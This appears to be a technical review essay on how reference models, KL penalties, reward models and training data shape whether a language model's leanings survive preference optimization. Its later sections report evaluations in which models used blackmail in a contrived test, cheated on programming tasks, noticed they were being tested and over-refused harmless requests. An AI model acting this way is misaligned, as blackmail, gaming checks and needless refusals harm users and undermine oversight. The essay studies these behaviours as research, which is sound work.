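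SimPO's loss pushes the average log-probabilities of the two responses in opposite directions with equal strength. In SimPER, the push on each response is proportional to p, the exponential of its average log-probability. At p(chosen) = 0.5 and p(rejected) = 0.1, the push on the chosen response is five times as strong, and the push against the rejected one weakens as p(rejected) falls. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues also say that under DPO the ratio of the two pushes becomes infinite as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. This overstates the problem, because the gradient of that probability shrinks too.

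SimPER also treats divided raters differently from SimPO. If a share s of raters prefers A to B, the average loss is

−(2s − 1) · ( p(A) − p(B) )

When raters split evenly between A and B, SimPER's average loss is zero whatever probabilities the model gives them, so these comparisons do nothing to remove a lean the model had when training began. SimPO's loss, by contrast, is lowest for the same even split when the two rewards are equal. When 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, SimPER's loss keeps falling as p(A) rises and p(B) falls, with no point at which the minority's view balances the majority's. Methods that leave out the reference model can therefore train toward quite different targets.

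### Online training with an entropy bonus

All the training described so far used fixed responses. In online training, the model generates new responses throughout, and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the entropy objective from which they derive SimPO also works online.

They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their algorithm, RLOO, samples several summaries of each post and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. In the ordinary runs, the reward included the usual KL penalty. In the others, it was

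r(y) − (β/|y|) · ln π(y)

where r(y) is the reward model's score. The second term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for responses that the trained model itself considers improbable. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against the dataset's reference summaries.

The 1-billion-parameter model trained well with the KL penalty at a learning rate of 1 millionth, but every run with the entropy bonus at that rate over-optimized, meaning the reward model's scores no longer reflected the quality of the summaries. At a tenth of the rate, well-behaved runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% for the SFT model. But a run with the bonus set to zero also won about 50%, so the low learning rate explains most of that success.

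The larger model did worse. Çağatan and Akgün lowered its learning rate to 1e-7 and then 5e-8, but every run over-optimized and none beat the SFT model. With a KL penalty, the same model trained successfully in the same number of steps at 1e-6, twenty times the lowest rate they tried without the penalty.

The bonus appears to have made matters worse. Entropy fell and then stayed stable in the good runs, but it rose in the runs that over-optimized. The bonus could favour bad text. If a model picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each has a log-probability of about −10.8, so the text gets a bonus of 10.8β, while fluent text at −1 per token gets only β. A KL penalty instead penalizes random text heavily.

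Rising entropy could still be a symptom of over-optimization rather than its cause. To check, the team reversed the sign of the entropy term to penalize entropy. This prevented over-optimization in the smaller model even at a weight of one millionth, which suggests that entropy did contribute. In the larger model, the reversed term either stopped learning or failed to prevent over-optimization, depending on its weight.

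Distance from the reference model did not predict which runs would fail. The KL divergence grew almost linearly in both models under the entropy bonus and ended at nearly the same value, but only the larger model's summaries deteriorated. Limiting the size of each update did not help either. PPO's clipping range restricts how much a response's probability can usefully change in one update. The team tightened it from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, and the larger model still over-optimized.

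A KL penalty doesn't always prevent over-optimization. In two runs that differed only in the penalty's weight, one model produced good summaries and the other over-optimized. The experiments cover only one task and two small models, with another language model as the judge. They show that an online run without a reference model can fail where a run with a well-tuned KL penalty succeeds, but they don't establish how often larger models would fail.

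### Why offline data can hide the missing safeguard

An offline loss compares only the responses in its dataset, so it cannot reward strange text from outside the dataset. In online training, the model can generate text that the reward model overrates, receive a high reward for it and learn to produce more. Training on a fixed dataset therefore provides part of the protection against such text that a reference model provides.

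The offline loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model has learned. At γ = 1, the weight on a SimPO pair is 50% when the reward difference is 1 and under 5% when it reaches 4. RLOO, however, continues to favour a sampled summary that scores higher than another, even if both already score far above anything in the original data.

These limits can also fail. Çağatan and Akgün trained the smaller Pythia model on the same summarization task with SimPO, using fixed preference pairs. At a learning rate of 1 millionth, which works for DPO, SimPO over-optimized at every margin they tried from 0 to 2, and larger margins made the over-optimization worse. At 0.2 millionths, it trained well. Meng and colleagues had warned that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerated, although they had not seen this in their own tuned runs.

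Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the reference model's contribution is small enough to ignore when the model is strong and the task is demanding. The problems that the reference prevents appear when a weak model is trained on an easy task. This could explain why SimPO succeeded on chat benchmarks but failed here, though its users still depend on a learning rate that suits their particular model.

### How online training can stay close without a penalty

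An online run can leave some of a model's leanings in place even with no KL term, because it learns only from responses that the model produces. Suppose a model gives stance A with probability p, and A's reward exceeds B's by Δ. The expected reward changes with the model's log-odds for A at the rate

p · (1 − p) · Δ

This rate is 0.25Δ at p = 0.5 and 0.0099Δ at p = 0.01, about 25 times smaller. If each step moves the log-odds in proportion to it, raising A from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as long as raising it from 10% to 50%. Real optimizers rescale their steps, so the exact times will differ, but a rare stance also seldom appears among the sampled responses.

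When the two stances earn equal rewards, Δ is zero and the expected update does not change the odds between them. Without a KL penalty, every split between equally rewarded stances is optimal, so the starting point determines which split the model ends with. With the penalty, the optimum is the reference model's split. In an ordinary run, the same SFT model is both the starting point and the reference, so the outcome is the same with or without the penalty. This is consistent with the partisan leans that persisted through GRPO in the experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues.

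The mechanism applies to individual questions and does not keep the whole model near its starting point. In the Pythia runs with an entropy bonus, the divergence from the reference kept growing even when the summaries were good, whereas a well-tuned KL penalty nearly stopped the growth after an initial improvement. The difference between consecutive versions of the model also increased during training. Online training without a penalty could therefore preserve a stance on questions that the reward ignores while changing the model considerably elsewhere.

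### A pull back toward pretraining

Pretraining may also affect a model after preference optimization is over. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to the distribution they learned in pretraining, and calls this elasticity. The paper's experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so no reference model or KL penalty could have caused the effect.

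In their theoretical argument, they treat a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a dataset well can also encode it briefly. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller amount of new data. Under their assumptions, adding new data worsens the model's fit to each of the first two datasets at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining dataset is 100,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

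The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. Developers actually train on them one after another, so the latest data can have far more influence than one would expect from its size. Ji and colleagues point out a different weakness, saying that their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset needs empirical study.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three successive checkpoints from each run. For each pair of checkpoints, they then trained the earlier one on the later one's responses (forward) and the later one on the earlier one's (backward). Training loss was lower backward than forward in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca data, the loss for the first two checkpoints was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. Some gaps were negligible, such as 0.1719 backward and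 0.1721 forward in one of the runs on truthful answers.

The two directions use different texts, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that going backward was easier. If the earlier checkpoint wrote simpler responses, any model would have a lower loss on them. The backward runs also returned to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model.

The second experiment is more relevant to whether old behaviour comes back. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the desirable examples scored higher at first, but once the opposite training began, they fell faster and ended up lower than models trained on fewer. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The drop was steeper in larger Qwen models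 (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (tested from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

Part of this pattern would occur without any pull toward pretraining. A model that rarely writes negative reviews has a high loss on them, so its first updates are large, and they shrink as negative reviews become more probable. This explains the fast drop and the later slowdown, but not why the most heavily trained models end up lowest. The second round of training also taught the undesirable behaviour directly, so the results could reflect either a return to pretraining or learning from the new data. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a better test. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training, which fits their explanation better than their own reversal does.

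The political models of Liu, Xu and colleagues are a closer parallel for values. They changed sides far more readily if they had held the new position before. But they had learned that position in an earlier round of fine-tuning, and the new data again argued for it. Ji and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without a reference model before reversing them, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty makes a later return more likely.

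## What released models show

Released models have gone through complete training pipelines, often at a much larger scale than academic experiments. Researchers can compare a finished model with an earlier checkpoint, or with its training data, to find out whether a leaning survived and at which stage it first appeared. They can rarely tell why it survived, because the data, the loss and the starting point all change from one stage to the next.

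### Gemini without reinforcement learning

In 2026, the Language Model Interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured how much of Gemini's behaviour is already in place after SFT. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual SFT data, then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

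An automated rater judged how often each model made the wrong decision in tests built around ethical dilemmas, and how often the model recognized that it was being tested. Other tests measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they answered harmful requests unsafely. In a programming task, the models had to optimize an algorithm timed by a script they could not edit, and a rater counted attempts to cheat. Automated raters also looked for unwanted behaviour in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, but many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

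The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly across the tests. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, a result they had not expected. They warn against applying it to other model families and say that future versions of Gemini may differ.

A KL penalty that kept the production models close to the SFT model would produce this result, but so would several other things. If the rewards came mostly from tasks such as mathematics and programming, they would do little to change how a model handles a dilemma. The rewards could also have favoured the same conduct as the SFT examples, leaving nothing to change. Behaviour can also change without affecting overall rates, because two models may refuse equally often but refuse different requests.

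The team does not say whether Google used a KL penalty or, if so, how much weight it had. To isolate the penalty's effect, they would have to run the later stages from the same SFT model with and without it. The comparison also does not separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, which the team's next experiment begins to do.

### Why deleting bad examples often fails

In a follow-up post, the same Google DeepMind team report that when SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, deleting the SFT examples that display it often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy.

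Researchers studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT. It expressed negative emotion when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had none of these traits after its own SFT, so the researchers put parts of Olmo's SFT data into Gemini's training to see which part caused the difference.

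The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, each time with answers from different "teacher" models. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Training on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar contrast with training on Gemini's. The difference must have come from the answers, because the pretrained model and the prompts were the same in every run.

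Negative emotion fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, but the choice of teacher hardly affected it. The pretrained Gemini model still showed significantly more negative emotion than the pretrained Olmo model after both were trained on the same Olmo data, so pretraining seems to have contributed to this trait. By contrast, SFT answers explain most of the other two traits.

The team then changed only the roughly 7% of prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on these prompts removed the date confusion, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail when the team changed the 5% of prompts where either model's answer involved role-play.

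Replacing an answer shows the model a different way to behave, but if the answer is only deleted, the model generalizes from Gemini's other answers. The team do not know whether the model picks up milder versions of the trait that the filter missed or infers a general character that includes the trait. They doubt that the teacher passes on its traits through hidden statistical patterns in unrelated text, because that effect depends on the teacher and student sharing initial weights, and these two models did not.

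Blackmail was especially hard to prevent. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to increase it. This result should be read with some caution because Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail in the test, so its low rate partly reflects weaker ability. However, the Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers usually noticed the opportunity and was the least likely of the tested models to act on it.

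These experiments concern the SFT model, which usually becomes the reference model. A developer who filters the SFT data and then uses the resulting model as the reference may be anchoring training to the trait the filter was meant to remove. The experiments also complicate the first Gemini result. The teacher in these runs was a finished model, and the team note that behaviour instilled in a teacher by reinforcement learning is easy to pass on later. So even if SFT accounts for most of a new model's behaviour, some of that behaviour may have come from the preference optimization of an older model.

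### From political text to political answers

The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data for every stage, whereas outsiders cannot inspect Gemini's. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political content of Olmo's data with the model's answers. It also examines Falcon2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data do not overlap with Olmo's or with each other's.

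They took large samples from each dataset and had two language models label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, across different wordings and instructions. The team combined the answers into a score between −1 and 1 on each of eight policy issues and calculated similar scores for the documents. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the correlation between the eight data scores and the eight model scores after each stage.

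| Training stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Political text is rarer in the SFT and DPO data than in the pretraining data, but it leans further left. Olmo's stances pointed in the same direction at every checkpoint and differed only in strength. The average correlation across all models and datasets was 0.88. It was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, but many of Pythia's answers were invalid and the result was not statistically significant.

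Ceron and colleagues infer that the match between data and answers already exists after pretraining. They describe it as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the model in proportion. The stances in the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Olmo's answers would probably match Falcon's training data almost as well as its own. A high correlation therefore cannot show which data a model learned its stances from. It also does not measure how strong the stances are overall, because doubling every stance score would leave the correlation unchanged.

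The DPO stage depends on the difference in stance between the two responses in each pair, so counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents is the wrong measure for that stage.

Olmo's pretraining, SFT and DPO data also all leaned the same way, so one cannot tell from the finished model which would have prevailed if they had conflicted. In the *Value Drifts* experiments, the later stage's effect was clear because SFT on WildChat quickly replaced the pretrained models' stances with neutral answers.

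### Who still trains against a reference model

Olmo's developers also publish their training settings, which show where a reference model could have had an influence. The first version, *OLMo* (2024), used DPO with β set to 0.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists a KL penalty among its settings for reinforcement learning with PPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) kept the reference model in DPO but removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning.

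Olmo 3's DPO stage used β = 5, which pulls the model toward the reference model much less strongly than the same value would in ordinary DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the Olmo version of the loss divides each response's log-ratio, between the trained model and the reference model, by the response's length. For a 200-token response, β = 5 therefore works like β = 0.025 in ordinary DPO, and the raters' preferences count four times as much as they would at β = 0.1. For a 10,000-token response, it works like β = 0.0005. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, so the reference model may have had very little weight on responses that long.

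The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning because the model can change more freely without it, and because they found that removing it did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. They call this common practice and cite the open model GLM-4.5 and two recent training methods. One of these methods is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty for departing from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, but *BFS-PO* (2026) confirms that DAPO does not.

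The Olmo developers' experience contrasts with that of Çağatan and Akgün, whose larger summarization model over-optimized in every run without a KL penalty. The source of the reward may explain some of the difference. Olmo's rewards came largely from programs that check a mathematical answer, run code against tests or verify that a response follows an instruction, and these are harder to exploit than a reward model that scores summaries. Even so, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when the model was rewarded only at the end of a task. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so the result may not apply to a model that is already capable.

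Some developers keep the penalty but measure it from a different model. *Target Policy Optimization* notes that the original GRPO used a fixed reference such as the SFT model, while later variants may use the current version of the model instead. A reference that changes during training limits how far each update can move the model but does not keep the model near the SFT model's odds.

Other recent models still use a fixed reference in both stages. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), a paper on the Bielik family of Polish language models, describes training with a variant of DPO at a β of 0.1, then with GRPO at a KL weight of 0.001. At that weight, by the formula for the RLHF target, a reward advantage of only 0.005 would outweigh reference odds of 100 to 1, though the true figure will differ because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers. A recipe can therefore include a KL penalty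 that hardly restricts how far the model moves from the reference.

All of these developers chose DPO or a variant of it over SimPO, even though SimPO had higher chat scores in 2024. They come from only two projects, so their choices are little evidence of what the largest commercial laboratories do. But they show that a reference model's influence can vary widely among models "trained against a reference model", and that a single model may be trained with a reference in one stage and without one in the next.

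Olmo 3's political stances kept the same direction through a reinforcement learning stage that had no KL penalty, so a penalty in that stage cannot have preserved them. The rewards may have done little to change them. About half of the roughly 172,000 prompts for the chat version were mathematics and programming, 22% tested instruction following, and 29% were general chat. Nothing suggests that the rewards favoured a particular side on contested questions.

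The DPO data for the reasoning version were not about values either. The team paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Training an SFT model to imitate the stronger model's answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, but using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. The model learned from the gap in ability between the two Qwen models. If those models tend to take the same position on a policy, such pairs leave Olmo's position mostly unchanged.

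The Olmo team paid some attention to values when choosing their SFT data. For example, they removed answers whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", because Chinese companies had developed the models that wrote most of the answers. Google DeepMind's results suggest that deleting such answers may not be enough, and that replacing them with another model's answers would be more reliable.

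### Values that enter through the reward model

Dropping the KL penalty removes the reference model from the optimization target but leaves the reward in place. A reward model is usually a language model with further training, so it may have leanings of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama.

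The team had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words from two lists validated by psychologists. One list covers agency (individual goals and achievement), with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion (relationships with other people), with words such as "love" and "friends".

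Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

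To find the source of the reward models' preferences, Christian and colleagues examined the language models they were built on. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave higher probabilities to the same kinds of words that the reward models favoured. The researchers also compared each instruction-tuned Llama model with each instruction-tuned Gemma model, across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

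The developers of the reward models may still have used different preference data, so the team trained its own reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stabilized without closing. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

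Reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, remained different from the other two even after training on 100,000 pairs. A clear gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a term to the loss to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may also have preserved the original model's values.

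This is a second route by which pretraining can influence a chat model. Unlike the first, it gets stronger as β falls, because the RLHF target divides every reward by β. Suppose a reward model scores an answer about love 0.2 higher than an answer about freedom because of the language model it was built on, with no support from the raters. At β = 0.1, this adds 2 nats to the target's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. At β = 0.01, it adds 20 nats. Lowering β to reduce the reference model's influence would therefore amplify the reward model's leanings. If a developer builds both models from the same pretrained model, as in InstructGPT, the same leaning can enter the target twice, through the reference model and through the reward.

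The experiments test only reward models, and only on one-word answers. They do not measure how much of the difference would appear in a chat model's longer responses, where many other features affect the reward.

DPO, SimPO and ORPO have no separate reward model, but they avoid this route only when people, rather than an AI model, choose the preferred responses. Meng and colleagues used an automatic ranking model to label pairs for SimPO, and any values that model had inherited could have affected the labels. Reinforcement learning with an AI judge raises the same concern. Olmo 3 was trained this way without a KL penalty, with Qwen3 32B scoring its answers to open-ended chat prompts. Olmo 3 could therefore have picked up Qwen's leanings, despite its different pretraining history.

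### When the reward is about values

OpenAI researchers designed reinforcement learning rewards to change conduct and obtained a very different result from the Gemini comparison, which might suggest that reinforcement learning leaves a model's values largely as SFT made them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of these data with realistic conversations in which the reward depended on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction.

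They tested both models on 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, covering deception, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and other matters. The model with the additional training did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

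The effect also spread across subjects. In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

A control run helps reconcile these results with Gemini's. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The reward had to distinguish good conduct from bad, because exposure to the right topics was not enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning may leave values unchanged because its rewards rarely make that distinction.

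Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues considered only prompts that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real users, with a smaller average gain of 3.6 points.

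The experiment changed the rewards but did not vary a KL penalty, so it does not measure how much a reference model limits the effect of such training. Raters would also largely agree about the traits tested, since few people want a model to invent a medical citation. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that divide raters almost evenly, where the reference model matters most.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the new behavior would last. They fine-tuned both the trained model and a version from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On general questions about alignment, the earlier version's score fell by 0.46, while the trained model's fell by only 0.07. The earlier version had received no reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the beneficial traits or simply from a large amount of reinforcement learning. If the amount of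 training explains it, reinforcement learning could entrench an unwanted leaning just as firmly.
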